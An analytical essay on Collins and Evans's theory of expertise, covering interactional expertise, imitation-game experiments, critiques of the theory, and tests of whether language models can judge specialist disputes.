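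Collins and Evans's claim about scientists outside their own field is probably too strong. A statistician can often find a mistake in a medical trial without having run one, and a physicist will usually read a graph better than a person who left school at sixteen. Their claim that scientists tend to be overconfident about distant fields is more plausible.

### The kinds of expertise

Collins and Evans base their main categories on their own experience as sociologists studying science. A sociologist who arrives at a laboratory to study a science usually begins with no expertise in it. After enough time among the scientists, some can discuss the work competently without being able to do it, which Collins and Evans call interactional expertise. A few learn enough to contribute to the field, and so have contributory expertise.

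Collins failed completely to acquire interactional expertise in the theory of amorphous semiconductors, which are solids without a regular crystal structure. In research on whether people can bend metal by paranormal means, he went beyond interactional expertise and published an experimental paper in *Nature* in 1975. Collins and Evans take such experiences as evidence that expertise is real. If "expert" were only a label people give one another, sociologists would not have to work so hard to become competent, and would not fail when they tried.

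Art critics also have interactional expertise, since they discuss paintings they could not paint. Collins and Evans think it reasonable for critics to be the main judges of art, and perhaps for ordinary viewers to judge too, because artists make their work for other people to experience. Scientists do not make theories mainly for an audience, so Collins and Evans want to give the people who do the research more weight than its critics.

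*Referred expertise* is contributory expertise in one field that helps a person in another. The managers of a large gravitational wave project came from high-energy physics. They could not have built the detectors, but they knew from their earlier careers what it takes to contribute to a science. One scientist complained that after two years the project manager still did not know what detecting the waves involved. A manager thought that coordinating so many specialists was the more technically sophisticated job. Collins and Evans side mostly with the manager, though they mention General Groves as an awkward exception, because he ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, without having been a scientist.

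*Translation* means conveying knowledge between groups that do not understand each other. A translator needs interactional expertise in both fields and a skill like that of a journalist, teacher or novelist, which Collins and Evans find hard to define. In Cumbria, a translator might have put the farmers' objection to fenced plots into terms a radiation scientist would take seriously.

*Discrimination* means judging a claim without needing to know the science, by asking whether the person making it belongs to the right networks, has been wrong before, or stands to gain from being believed. Collins and Evans's example is cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can happen at around room temperature. Martin Fleischmann, who helped to found the field, knew far more about it than the newspaper readers who dismissed it. But the readers knew that mainstream scientists had stopped taking the claim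 seriously, which was more useful for practical purposes.

Almost everyone can use general social knowledge to judge whom to trust on technical questions, and some people have also learned to judge a particular institution. The Cumbrian farmers had dealt with the authorities at Sellafield for decades and had specific reasons to doubt them. Wynne described apprentices at a plant handling radioactive materials who saw no need to learn about radiation because they relied on their social knowledge of the company. Collins and Evans ask whether this was any different from the trust people show when they pay a cheque into a bank without studying economics. Unless the apprentices had learned something about this employer in particular, they were using the same general ability as everyone else.

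General discrimination also depends on news coverage. During the MMR scare, many people thought the evidence was evenly balanced because the press had covered both sides equally. They made the same sort of judgement as the readers who dismissed cold fusion, but from worse information.

Collins and Evans admit that they do not know how much weight to give each kind of expertise in a decision. An official who follows their theory can conclude that a farmer, a project manager and a sociologist all have relevant expertise, but cannot determine whose view should prevail if they disagree.

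### How two groups can combine what they know

Collins and Evans argue that when two groups each have contributory expertise, only one needs interactional expertise in the other's field. The ministry's scientists could have learned enough about hill farming to understand what the farmers were telling them. The farmers did not have to learn any radiation science. Nobody was asking them to replace the scientists, who only had to add the farmers' knowledge to their own.

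Collins and Evans conclude that only the group with interactional expertise can take responsibility for combining the two bodies of knowledge. The other group cannot check the result because it does not understand half of what went into it. Collins and Evans therefore recommend that this group have a representative who knows enough about both fields to make sure the work is done honestly. For the farmers, they suggest a Greenpeace scientist or Wynne himself.

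This places the main duty on the ministry's scientists, who had little to lose by ignoring it. Collins and Evans say they leave power and vested interests out of their discussion. They hope more organisations will act as neutral translators for uncertified experts, without campaigning, and concede "a certain naivety" in this. In 2002 most organisations able to do this were campaigning groups.

### The technical and political phases

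Collins and Evans divide a decision into a technical phase, in which people with relevant expertise judge what is true, and a political phase, in which citizens and those affected judge what to do. The two phases can occur at the same time. Evans explains in *Science and democracy in the third wave* that they meant "phase" in the scientific sense, in which ice and water are two phases of the same substance. If the technical and political phases conflict, the political phase has priority.

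The authors contrast the two phases in four ways:

| | Political phase | Technical phase |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | Open, and a proper part of the decision | May influence the work, but participants should try to keep it out |
| Right to take part | Comes from being a citizen or having a stake | Comes from relevant expertise |
| Representation | A vote or survey can record people's views | Experts have to respond in person as the work develops |
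| Delegation | A solicitor or other proxy can act for someone | Nobody can exercise a skill on another person's behalf |

Collins and Evans use a thought experiment to explain why they think rights and expertise differ. Suppose that just before the Chernobyl accident, a group of London financiers had bought the Cumbrian farms as a private weekend resort and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have owned the sheep and gained many of the rights that go with having a stake, but they would still have known nothing about hill farming. The farmers would have lost those rights but kept their knowledge, so they should still have belonged to the core-set. The financiers could have sent a solicitor to argue about compensation, but not to judge technical questions such as whether a ewe will eat straw.

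The rule on delegation is compatible with the advice that the farmers should have had a representative, if the representative only translates. A Greenpeace scientist could have explained the farmers' objection to the fences, but would have had to go back to the farmers when the ministry proposed a different experiment.

The distinction is harder to apply when the people who know something also have something to gain. In disputes over a new quarry, local people know precisely how it would harm the area, but often know less about how it would benefit the rest of the county. Collins and Evans count this knowledge as expertise, though one-sided. Local people's interests differ, however, because owners of expensive houses expect prices to fall, while people on weekly wages may expect jobs. A labourer may therefore have expert knowledge of the damage and still vote for the quarry. Collins and Evans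 accept that nobody may be able to separate expertise from interests in practice, but maintain that an analyst can.

They also deny that decisions by a small group of experts are bad in themselves. In Britain, a committee made up mostly of economists sets interest rates once the targets are in place, and in 2002 Collins and Evans saw little demand for ordinary citizens to join it. This shows that people will accept such an arrangement in some fields, but they might not accept it for nuclear power, where they may disagree about the targets themselves.

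### The farmers and the activists again

According to Collins and Evans, two groups of specialists in Cumbria failed to work together, and only one of them had certificates. They object to calling this a conflict between experts and the public. They agree with Wynne that officials should have listened to the farmers, but the choice of description matters when someone has to decide who else to invite. A shopkeeper in the same valley would have had a claim to be heard about the ban's effect on local trade, but not to help design the bentonite trial.

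Collins and Evans go further than the evidence when they say that the farmers had long experience of sheep on mildly radioactive grassland, because the nuclear site had been there since soon after the Second World War. Nobody had measured the caesium on those fells before 1986, and farmers could not see or taste it, so they could hardly have learned from experience how it behaved. Collins and Evans do not need this claim, because the farmers' knowledge of grazing and of when lambs had to be sold is enough to make them experts on hill farming.

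The AIDS activists fit the theory better. They already knew things about patients' lives that researchers needed, but they gained a place in the scientific discussion only after acquiring interactional expertise. Collins and Evans want people in the activists' position to be heard earlier. But the activists also had power over researchers that the Cumbrian farmers lacked, so better translation might have helped the farmers less than Collins and Evans hope.

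The distinction between phases also helps in assessing the complaint that leading activists did not represent everyone with AIDS. A person can explain why patients drop out of a trial without being a typical patient, but needs some kind of mandate to say how much risk patients would accept to get a drug sooner. The activists did both, often in the same meeting.

Collins and Evans apply the same reasoning to smaller cases. A British scientific committee concluded that the weedkiller 2,4,5-T was safe if workers took the right precautions, and farm workers replied that nobody could take them in real working conditions. People with repetitive strain injury have told researchers that they, not doctors, are the experts on living with it. Collins and Evans agree that both groups knew something important, but reject the inference that the general public has similar expertise. For the train and aircraft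 crashes they recommend fewer judges, though they would include specialists from environmental and safety groups as well as official ones.

### Four types of science

How much the public should contribute also depends on the subject. Collins and Evans count the users of cars and computers as experts of a sort, because a design succeeds only if people want to use it. For subjects where users have no such role, they distinguish four types of science.

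*Normal science* has no major disputes. Scientists can act as consultants, and citizens decide what to do with their advice. A court case may still reopen a settled matter, because lawyers can question even routine methods.

*Golem science* is unsettled, but the core-set should eventually agree. The name comes from the golem of Jewish legend, a powerful but clumsy creature that Collins and Trevor Pinch had used as an image of science in their popular books. Examples include how strongly the cattle disease BSE is linked to the human brain disease CJD, and whether certain genetically modified potatoes damage rats' stomachs. Collins and Evans think that only people in specialist laboratories or medical schools should influence the answers. The public still has a larger role than in normal science, because a government may have to act before there is an answer, and because officials may have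 asked the scientists questions that don't address people's worries. As the core-set moves towards agreement, perhaps over decades, the public's role shrinks again.

In *historical science*, researchers study a single course of events that they cannot repeat in a laboratory, such as the effect of genetically modified crops on the countryside. Collins and Evans do not expect scientists to agree on such questions in the foreseeable future, because the systems are too complicated to model accurately and may be chaotic. They therefore want lasting institutions in which experts and non-experts deal with the uncertainty together.

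*Reflexive historical science* is further complicated because the outcome depends on what people decide to do. Future warming, for example, depends partly on political choices about emissions. Specialists in policy and society therefore join the technical phase. The public's part is larger still, because many policies fail unless people cooperate with them. Whether household recycling lowers greenhouse gas emissions depends on what people do and on how much fuel it takes to collect and process the waste.

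The public's role grows mostly in the political phase. When experts cannot say what will happen, citizens have more to decide, but the uncertainty does not make them better judges of climate models.

Climate change also shows a weakness in the classification, because parts of one subject can belong to different types. Climate scientists have long agreed that human emissions are warming the planet, but they still disagree about how fast it will warm. It is also hard to tell in advance whether a core-set will reach agreement within a useful time, and a company that dislikes the science has an incentive to call it permanently uncertain.

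### The problem of astrology

Experience alone does not show that a person's knowledge is relevant. An astrologer may have practised for thirty years, belong to a community of astrologers and have skills that beginners lack. Collins and Evans argue that someone must choose the relevant fields before looking for experts within them, but admit that they have "almost nothing to say" about how to make that choice. They suggest asking whether a group's knowledge is continuous with that of the core-set. For example, a farmer's knowledge of what sheep eat connects with a radiation ecologist's knowledge of what is in the grass, but astrology does not connect with either.

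This suggestion helps with easy cases, but the ministry's scientists did not see the connection with farming either. Collins and Evans claim the right, as experts on knowledge, to overrule those scientists. They expect views about their list of acceptable fields to change over time.

Their next major work, *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), did not remove the difficulty. It arranged the different kinds of expertise in a "Periodic Table". Evans explains that contributory and interactional expertise belong to the technical phase, while the political phase relies on abilities available to all citizens, including "meta-expertise", or expertise about experts. People use meta-expertise when they take a broken car to a garage and a broken leg to a hospital.

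Collins later took two dimensions from the table and added them to the usual one, how far a person has progressed in a skill. The new dimensions were how much contact the person has had with a field's tacit knowledge and how few people share that field. He also stopped treating interactional expertise as rare. Each gravitational wave physicist has hands-on experience of only a narrow part of the work and knows the rest mainly through talk, so nearly all of them depend on interactional expertise. Jobs like the sociologist's, in which someone learns the language without doing any of the research, are rare.

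### Valuing science as a moral choice

In 2002 Collins and Evans simply declared a preference for a society where specialists judge what is true within their specialism. They later developed this into *elective modernism*, the choice to value science for moral reasons. In *The politics and policy of the Third Wave*, Collins, Weinel and Evans (2010) used it to oppose both technocracy and "technological populism". They wanted governments to ask and answer as many technical questions as is reasonable, as publicly as possible, before making the decision, which is always political.

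According to Evans, the second wave discredited the usual reason for valuing science, which is that it comes closer to the truth than anything else. He bases the case for science instead on the values that scientists try to follow, even when they fall short of them. These include testing theories against observation, judging claims regardless of who made them, sharing results, and writing clearly. Evans compares this with democracy. People do not give up on democracy because an election was corrupt, and they need a democratic ideal to call it corrupt. Similarly, a critic needs scientific values to say that tobacco companies behaved unscientifically when they prolonged the argument about smoking.

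Evans supports the values by imagining societies that hold the opposite ones. In one, experts never have to test what they say. In another, people judge an opinion by the speaker's sex or race, and in a third, they admire experts for being impossible to understand. Hardly anyone would choose to live in these societies, and the authors think no further proof is necessary.

Collins and Evans use elective modernism to exclude tea-leaf reading, which experience alone could not do. They give more weight to people who have built up their knowledge while trying to follow scientific values. But they admit that many "fringe" scientists are real experts who also follow most of these values. To exclude these scientists, Collins and Evans add that they prize originality much more than mainstream scientists do and care less about working within an accepted framework. This may describe fringe meetings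 accurately, but it is a worrying test for a government to use, because a scientist with a correct new idea could also fail it.

Collins and Evans (2017) defend their position at book length in *Why Democracies Need Science*, and two reviewers were dissatisfied with the book's appeal to what is self-evident. Bushanska, in *Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2017) Why Democracies Need Science*, quotes Collins and Evans telling readers who do not find the alternatives abhorrent that "there is something wrong with you". She thinks this limits criticism before it can begin. Shalizi, in *Common Sense Keeps Breaking Through*, points out that a believer in oracles could make the same kind of appeal by asking how anyone could prefer people who ignore the gods. The natural answer is that looking at the world tells people more about it than consulting an oracle does, but Collins and Evans avoid it.

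Shalizi is right that Collins and Evans give up too much. Observations can be far more reliable than the alternative even though they are sometimes wrong. The Danish studies of MMR deserved more weight than parents' memories because their method was more likely to reveal whether the vaccine caused autism. The researchers' honesty mattered largely because it made their results more reliable.

Elective modernism also commits Collins and Evans to defending fields with poor results. They argue that governments should keep consulting economic forecasters despite the forecasters' bad record. Shalizi suggests that a government could instead look for policies that do not depend on forecasts.

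### The Owls

In their 2017 book, Collins and Evans also propose a new body, called The Owls, to tell governments how strongly the relevant experts agree on a question. Bushanska describes its members as natural scientists who understand the sociology of science, and social scientists who accept both the second wave's criticisms and elective modernism. The name refers to an owl's ability to turn its head and look the other way, as the members would have to look at science from both sides.

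The Owls would report on scientific agreement as a social fact, which a later discovery might change, and would not say whether a claim is true. Collins and Evans insist that experts only advise, and that politicians may overrule even a strong consensus if they openly say so. Politicians may not distort the advice or deny that it exists. When they want to gamble on one side of uncertain evidence, as often happens in economic policy, they should acknowledge that there is a legitimate alternative.

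Under this rule, President Mbeki could still have refused to provide AZT, but he could not have told parliament that its safety was in serious doubt among specialists. Voters and opponents would have known he was making a choice. Collins and Evans therefore compare independent experts to a free press and independent judges, which also make it harder for a government to do whatever it likes.

Shalizi thinks such reports could be very valuable, especially if they accompanied reports on the science from a body like the American National Academy of Sciences. He is less sure that The Owls could describe the state of a debate without also judging the science. For example, when Weber campaigned against the large gravitational wave detector, The Owls could have interviewed physicists and learned that nearly all of them had dismissed his claim. But The Owls would have needed to understand the physics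 to tell Congress whether the physicists had good reasons or had merely stopped listening.

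## Experiments on whether outsiders can learn to judge

The members of The Owls would have to report on sciences that most of them had never practised. Collins and Evans think interactional expertise would be enough. They claim that years of conversation with specialists can teach a person to talk and judge as specialists do, and they have run experiments since 2004 to test this claim.

### Learning from talk alone

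*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) traces the idea to a 1990s dispute about artificial intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that computers could not be intelligent without bodies. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher, answered with the case of Madeleine, a woman who was almost totally disabled from birth but spoke fluently. Collins concluded that groups and individuals differ. Nobody would have developed a language for discussing tennis if nobody played it, but a person who has never played can learn that language from people who do.

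The strongest form of the claim is that such a person could do as well as a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, imagines someone blind and in a wheelchair since birth who comes to understand tennis as well as a lifelong player by talking to players. Collins and Evans call this a bold conjecture, but they now think it needs some modification because certain conditions present from birth affect how the brain develops.

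The conjecture is also hard to refute, as they acknowledge. Someone may fail the test because they haven't had enough conversation, or pass it because they learned from something other than talk.

### Colour blindness, perfect pitch and blindness

Collins and Evans use the imitation game, a parlour game that Alan Turing adapted into his test for machine intelligence. A judge who belongs to a group sends written questions to two hidden people. One belongs to the group and the other pretends to, and the judge tries to tell which is which.

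Colour-blind people spend their lives among people who see colours and talk about them, while most people with normal colour vision rarely discuss colour blindness with anyone who has it. Collins and Evans therefore expected colour-blind people to pass as colour-seeing, and colour-seeing people to fail when they pretended to be colour-blind. They expected a similar result for perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note without hearing another first. People who have perfect pitch live among people who don't, so they should find it easy to pretend they lack it.

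Collins gave the results in slides for a talk under the name of the Cardiff School of Social Sciences. The researchers calculated each score by subtracting the judges' wrong guesses from their right ones and dividing by the total number of judgements. Judges who guess at random score about 0, and judges who are always right score 1.

| Subject | Pretender expected to pass | Judges' score | Pretender expected to fail | Judges' score |
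|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour vision | Colour-blind person | 0.05 | Colour-seeing person | 0.33 |
| Perfect pitch | Person who has it | 0.00 | Person who lacks it | 0.73 |
| Sight | Blind person | 0.13 | Sighted person | 0.86 |

If no judge is undecided, a score of 0.86 means 93 right answers and 7 wrong ones in every hundred. Collins sometimes writes these scores as percentages, which makes them easy to mistake for the share of pretenders who passed.

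In one game the judge asked about Hawk-Eye, the camera system that decides whether a tennis ball is in or out. Of the four people who later read the answers, two thought the first respondent was blind, partly because he said that Hawk-Eye did not really alter the viewing. The other two thought he was sighted, one because he knew details unlikely to have appeared in audio news for blind people, and the other because the second respondent seemed unfamiliar with Hawk-Eye.

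All three comparisons matched Collins and Evans's predictions, though the result for colour vision was weak. A score of 0.33 means only about two right guesses for every wrong one. The judges also wrote their own questions, so blind judges may have done better partly because they asked harder questions.

In *The Modified Imitation Game* (2021), Arsal, Suss and colleagues removed that difference. They recorded eight blind and eight sighted people describing how they would cross a street, once truthfully and once pretending to belong to the other group. Other people then judged the transcripts one at a time. This version also produced evidence that people acquire such knowledge by spending time with the group that has it. Arsal and colleagues point out that some participants in the original games played several roles, although the analysis treated every result as independent. That can make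 a finding look more certain than it is.

### Collins's two physics tests

Collins took the test himself after about a decade of attending conferences on gravitational waves. He could not do the calculations or help build a detector. A physicist in the field emailed seven questions to Collins and to another specialist. The test did not allow mathematical questions.

One question was whether a spherical detector is equally sensitive to waves from every part of the sky. Another was about a laser interferometer, which detects a wave by comparing tiny changes in the length of two long arms. The physicist asked whether an interferometer could measure the effect of a wave that, in an imagined theory, makes a ring of particles grow and shrink while staying round. One respondent said yes, provided the physicists added the changes in the two arms instead of subtracting them. The other said it depended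 on where the wave came from.

Nine other specialists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was from Collins. Seven could not tell which, and two thought Collins was the physicist. Retellings often exaggerate the result. According to OpenScience's *Scientific Expert or Not. Does it matter?*, for example, seven of the nine picked Collins.

The conditions helped the outsider, because the organisers edited out signs of personal style and nobody asked personal questions, such as who had supervised his doctorate. The test also compared one outsider with one physicist, so hurried answers from the physicist could have produced the same verdict.

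Collins was less involved with the field after the mid-2000s and wanted to know how much he had forgotten. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016), he reports a larger test with eight new questions. One was about the noise physicists avoid by building a detector underground and cooling it, and another was about which telescopes astronomers should use if they hear about a signal a day late.

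Nine people answered: Collins, three gravitational wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work. The markers gave each of the 72 answers between 1 and 4 points, so totals could range from 8 to 32. These are the average totals:

| Marked by | Gravitational wave physicists | Collins | Other physicists | Social scientists |
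|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four gravitational wave physicists | 27 | 25 | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 27 | 27 | 23 | 20 |
| Two other social scientists | 19 | 20 | 17 | 19 |
| Collins | 23 | 28 | 13 | 11 |
| Two physicists from other fields | 22 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The specialists rated Collins almost as highly as they rated one another. They rated the other physicists only two points above the social scientists, although one of them had attended seminars on the subject and reviewed papers for committees. This supports Collins and Evans's view that scientists outside their own field are much like members of the public, though only three such scientists took part.

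The two social scientists with no background in the subject scored every group between 17 and 20. They could not tell specialists from people who were mostly guessing. Collins infers that the public is "very easy to fool". Two people are weak evidence for that, but the result matches what happened with AZT and MMR.

The last row of the table is awkward for Collins. One of the physicists from other fields gave the specialists 25 and Collins 19, about the same score as the other non-specialists received. Collins finds this puzzling and suggests that the physicist may have reacted to style.

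### Fluency and judgement

Passing these tests shows that a person can talk like a specialist, but not that they would judge a live dispute well. Collins's own marking gives some reason for doubt, since he gave himself 28 points and the specialists 23.

Collins was convinced that the physicists were wrong on the question about building underground. Wind changes the density of the air, which slightly alters its gravitational pull on a detector's mirrors, and he thought the main reason to build underground was to avoid this effect. That answer had been reasonable ten years earlier, but physicists had since found that tiny ripples in the ground matter more, and that avoiding them means digging much deeper. If a government had asked Collins how deep to dig, he would have given convincing but out-of-date advice.

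Collins thinks a short conversation could correct mistakes of this kind, but that his knowledge of the physicists themselves would be harder to recover. When the physicists picked up their first accepted signal in September 2015, he saved 104 of the emails they exchanged over two days. The emails came from 45 people, and he roughly knew 20 of them. A few years earlier he would have known about 40. When he did not know a sender, he could not tell how seriously to take the argument.

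Collins calls this missing skill "domain-specific discrimination", the ability of specialists to judge one another's claims by what they know of the people making them. His main example is a 1996 paper in which Joseph Weber claimed that his old detections matched bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked physicists about the paper and found that he was the only one who had read it. They had stopped believing Weber, so they ignored a paper that looked respectable to an outsider.

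Even a fluent outsider who knows the people may have no right to decide. In 2000 Collins argued with Barry Barish, who directed LIGO, the American gravitational wave observatory. They disagreed about whether tests on a 40-metre prototype had ruled out unknown sources of noise in LIGO's four-kilometre detectors. Barish said that the prototype was already quiet enough and that the detectors' extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a technique the larger detectors would need to get more light into them. It had not. Barish agreed that power recycling could create new noise, but called this a routine technical problem.

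Collins had asked a good question, though he based his case on the arguments of a dissatisfied LIGO scientist. He and Evans still think the decision belonged to Barish, who had to act on his judgement and take responsibility for it. They would give fluent outsiders more influence if the public were at risk. If gravitational waves caused cancer in people living near power lines, for example, an outsider could press the physicists to report doubts they normally set aside. The physicists would not need to change their minds about whether they had detected strong waves, but they should describe the uncertainty more cautiously to whoever had to decide.

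### Disputes over the concept

Plaisance and Kennedy (2014) thought Collins and Evans had made interactional expertise too hard to acquire. They wanted the term to cover anyone who could interact "interestingly and productively" with specialists, so that scientists would recognise what lay communities had to offer. They also objected that the imitation game set an impossibly high standard. Collins and Evans replied that they had never required anyone to pass it. In their view, a person who claims the expertise should at least be able to imagine passing a fair version, and should say how much time they have spent talking with the specialists.

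Collins and Evans mainly fear that a looser definition of expertise would include parents who blamed MMR for their children's autism. They advise anyone proposing a definition to test it on this case, and insist that no definition may let the typical parent claim expertise on the question. This builds the answer they want into the definition, although they also ask for one that is not circular. Another of their checks, whether a person can tell which papers the specialists take seriously, avoids this problem because most of the parents would fail it regardless of what anyone thinks of their cause.

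A second group of critics questioned whether talk is enough. Goddiksen, in *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise* (2014), found "substantial inconsistencies" in how Collins and Evans used their terms. According to Collins and Evans, Goddiksen also treated classroom teaching as a source of interactional expertise. They answer that students learn science as teachers present it and miss the unwritten knowledge that researchers pass on in conversation. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte, in *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise* (2014), replied similarly.

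Another critic, Ribeiro, found that people with more exposure to practical work understood it better. Collins and Evans respond that such people also hear more of the talk that goes with the work. They may be right, but outside a laboratory it is hard to separate exposure to the work from exposure to the talk. Epstein thinks the AIDS activists' command of scientific language contributed less to their success than Collins and Evans suppose.

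### Language models and the fringe paper

Collins needed years to learn to talk like a physicist, but language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now produce specialist talk for anyone within seconds. As recently as 2016, Collins called fluent speech by computers "a distant dream". A written imitation game is weaker evidence than it used to be, because a pretender could get the answers from a model.

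In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) argue that language models lack the knowledge specialists use to decide what to ignore. Their main evidence is an earlier study in which Collins sent gravitational wave physicists a paper by a physics professor attacking the standard design of interferometers, in which light travels through a vacuum. One physicist called the paper "professionally done", but all of the physicists decided not to pursue it.

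Collins combined the physicists' reasons with his own knowledge of the field into a list of eight. The physicists had never heard of the journal or the author, and had not come across similar work by him. The author had few scientific achievements, and the journal's contributors mostly cited one another. The style seemed wrong, and the paper resembled attacks on relativity that physicists had dismissed long ago. Collins added that the physicists' training had directed their attention elsewhere.

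According to Collins and Thorne, scientists learn to make nearly all these judgements by talking in small groups, which models cannot join. But a model with a search engine could check several of the reasons in written sources, for example by looking up the author's publications and seeing who cites the journal. Collins and Thorne accept that models might find similar criteria in written sources, but they think physicists would not trust a statistical measure that also ruled out every radical new idea. They did not test whether any model would dismiss the paper.

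Weber's 1996 paper would be a harder test, because physicists ignored it without writing down why. In 2015 Collins and his colleagues found that the paper still passed the automatic screening of the main online archive for physics papers. That software only sorted submissions, so its failure to flag the paper does not show what a current language model would do.

### The goat and the car

Collins and Thorne tested models on the Monty Hall puzzle, in which one of three boxes holds a car and the other two hold goats. A contestant chooses box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat. The contestant should now switch to B, because the chance that the car is in A is still one in three, which leaves two in three for B.

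In 2023 Colin Fraser asked ChatGPT about a version of the Monty Hall problem with glass doors that let the contestant see the car. ChatGPT still recommended switching. Later releases of ChatGPT answered correctly, and Collins and Thorne suggest that this was because people had discussed the puzzle online or developers had corrected the answer by hand. Collins then invented a version in which the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT solved that too. Collins and Thorne admit that how it did so "remains a puzzle". This is a problem for their explanation, since nobody had published that version.

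In April 2025 they tried another variation, in which survivors of an apocalypse play the game. A goat that gives milk might then be worth more than a car without petrol. A contestant who wants a goat should keep box A, which has a two in three chance of holding one. They asked 20 models and model settings, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok 3 and DeepSeek R1. All 20 recommended switching to B, and none considered that the contestant might want a goat. All ten people who answered the same question raised that possibility.

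This comparison was not quite fair. Collins and Thorne first told the people about the original puzzle and its solution, which encouraged them to look for what had changed, whereas the models received only the new question. The researchers also discarded four of the 14 human replies, including a bare "yes" and a bare "no". Two of the remaining ten people got the odds wrong, while none of the models did. Still, the models missed something that most people would find obvious.

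Collins and Thorne expected models to solve this version within a year or two, once people had written about it. Success would not confirm their explanation, because models could also succeed by getting better at reasoning. A fairer test would be to give newer models an unpublished puzzle.

Collins and Thorne also claim that models fail as soon as people ask questions that nobody has discussed in writing. ChatGPT solved Collins's own version of the puzzle, which suggests that the claim is too strong. They do accept that computers can contribute in fields where everyone agrees on the procedures. Mathematics comes close to this, because people can check a proof step by step without deciding whether they trust its source. A government that must act while a core-set is still divided has no such check, and has to know whose judgement the specialists respect.

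### Asking a model about vaccines

Models can still help lay people when specialists have reached agreement and written it down. Collins and Thorne asked, "Do vaccines cause autism?" and listed answers from 19 models and settings, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral. Every one rejected the link, and most mentioned Wakefield's discredited study or the large studies that followed. A parent who asked any of them would have had a better picture of specialist opinion than most newspaper readers had during the MMR scare. Collins and Thorne tested only the models' answers, not whether people who consult them judge better.

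The answers also depend on what people write and what developers permit. Collins and Thorne worry that political pressure could change both, and they plan to keep asking the same question. American health authorities have already changed one such text, the CDC's web page on vaccines and autism.

Models are likely to be less useful early in a dispute. In February 1998 a model would have found Wakefield's paper in a leading medical journal, but the large Danish study that contradicted it was not published until more than four years later. Specialists who doubted the paper could have explained why in conversation, but a model would have had access only to what they had written down.

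## The charge that the theory restores technocracy

Critics think that Collins and Evans's theory leaves citizens in a position similar to that of the outsider in Collins's two physics tests, who could pass only by answering a specialist's questions as they stood. In June 2003 *Social Studies of Science*, which had published the theory a year earlier, printed three critical replies and an answer. The critics mainly feared technocracy, because a government that begins by asking who has relevant expertise has already accepted somebody's view of what the question is.

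### The exchange of 2003

In *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003), Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and law, disputed the theory's reason for widening participation. Collins and Evans wanted governments to hear farmers and patients who knew something that certified experts did not. Jasanoff argued that participation also tests how experts have framed a problem. A person with no specialist knowledge may notice that a committee is studying the wrong thing, but a test of expertise would exclude that person.

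Collins and Evans (2003), in *King Canute meets the Beach Boys*, answered that framing belongs to the political phase, in which every citizen has a say. They have defended this answer ever since. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2017), in *STS as science or politics?*, complained that Jasanoff was still accusing them of missing "the politics that frames the debate". (STS stands for science and technology studies, the field to which all of them belong.)

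The answer works when somebody sets the question before the scientists begin. But scientists also make choices during the research, such as which harm to look for and how long to follow the patients. In the AIDS trials, a drug could count as working if it raised CD4 counts for a year or if it kept people alive for three. Patients had an obvious interest in that choice, and researchers made it during the technical phase.

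A more recent dispute, over the water in Flint, Michigan, raises the same problem. Marc Edwards, a specialist in lead contamination, found that the city's new supply was dissolving lead from the pipes, and the city went back to its old source. Parthasarathy, another critic of the theory, objects that Edwards's focus on lead kept him from appreciating other dangers, such as Legionnaires' disease. Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2025), in *Virtual diversity revisited*, reply that a better translator between residents and scientists would have dealt with all the complaints. They may be right, but residents were well placed to notice what Edwards had left out. They could do so only once he had started his work, so a public debate beforehand would not have been enough.

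Jasanoff's second objection was that institutions help to make expertise what it is, so it is not simply something a person has. *No funeral bells* (Jasanoff and Simmet, 2017) gives American examples. A 1946 law let companies and campaigners challenge government agencies in court, which made disputes over the agencies' facts a regular part of politics. In 1983 the National Research Council classed risk assessment as a science, although it mixes facts with value judgements. Ten years later the Supreme Court told judges to screen scientific testimony more actively, so they could now exclude a witness whom a jury might once have heard, even though the witness knew no less than before.

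Collins and Evans accept that institutions hand out the title of expert, but want grounds for saying who deserves it. Without such grounds, nobody could complain that a court had turned away a competent witness. Collins and colleagues add that their critics award degrees and referee papers as if some people know more than others. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks expertise is only a label, but a weaker one to Jasanoff, because institutions also influence what there is to know. For example, American laws that made companies produce safety data before selling certain products created knowledge, and work for specialists, that would not otherwise have existed.

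Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology, argued in *Constructing Expertise* (2003) that Collins and Evans were wrong to start from the core-set. By the time a core-set exists, somebody has already decided that its subject deserves laboratories and money. Rip wanted to study how specialised sciences form and who protects them while they grow. Before the Chernobyl forecast, for example, a government that carefully consulted the existing specialists could still have got a bad answer, because those specialists had not studied whether caesium stays mobile in peat.

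Collins and his colleagues can reply that policy is "a short-term business" and has to use the knowledge available at the time. That is true for a minister who must decide within a month. But over ten years a government can pay for new research, and the theory gives it little help in choosing which research to fund.

### Wynne's objection

In *Seasick on the Third Wave?*, Wynne (2003) accused Collins and Evans of taking the question as given and reducing public concerns to factual claims. He calls this "propositionalism", since a proposition is a statement that can be true or false. Suppose a resident objects to a nuclear power station. Officials interpret the objection as a claim that the reactor is unsafe, find it false, and conclude that the resident does not understand reactors. Wynne thinks this is how the deficit model keeps returning after officials have renounced it.

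Wynne later set out the reasoning more fully in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter “science”?* (2008). Calling something a "risk issue" implies that people are worried only about risk, and that those who still disagree with the experts must be ignorant of the science or hostile to it. But knowledge can fail by being irrelevant as well as by being poorly supported. An accurate estimate of accident risk, for example, does not answer a resident who asks who will run the plant.

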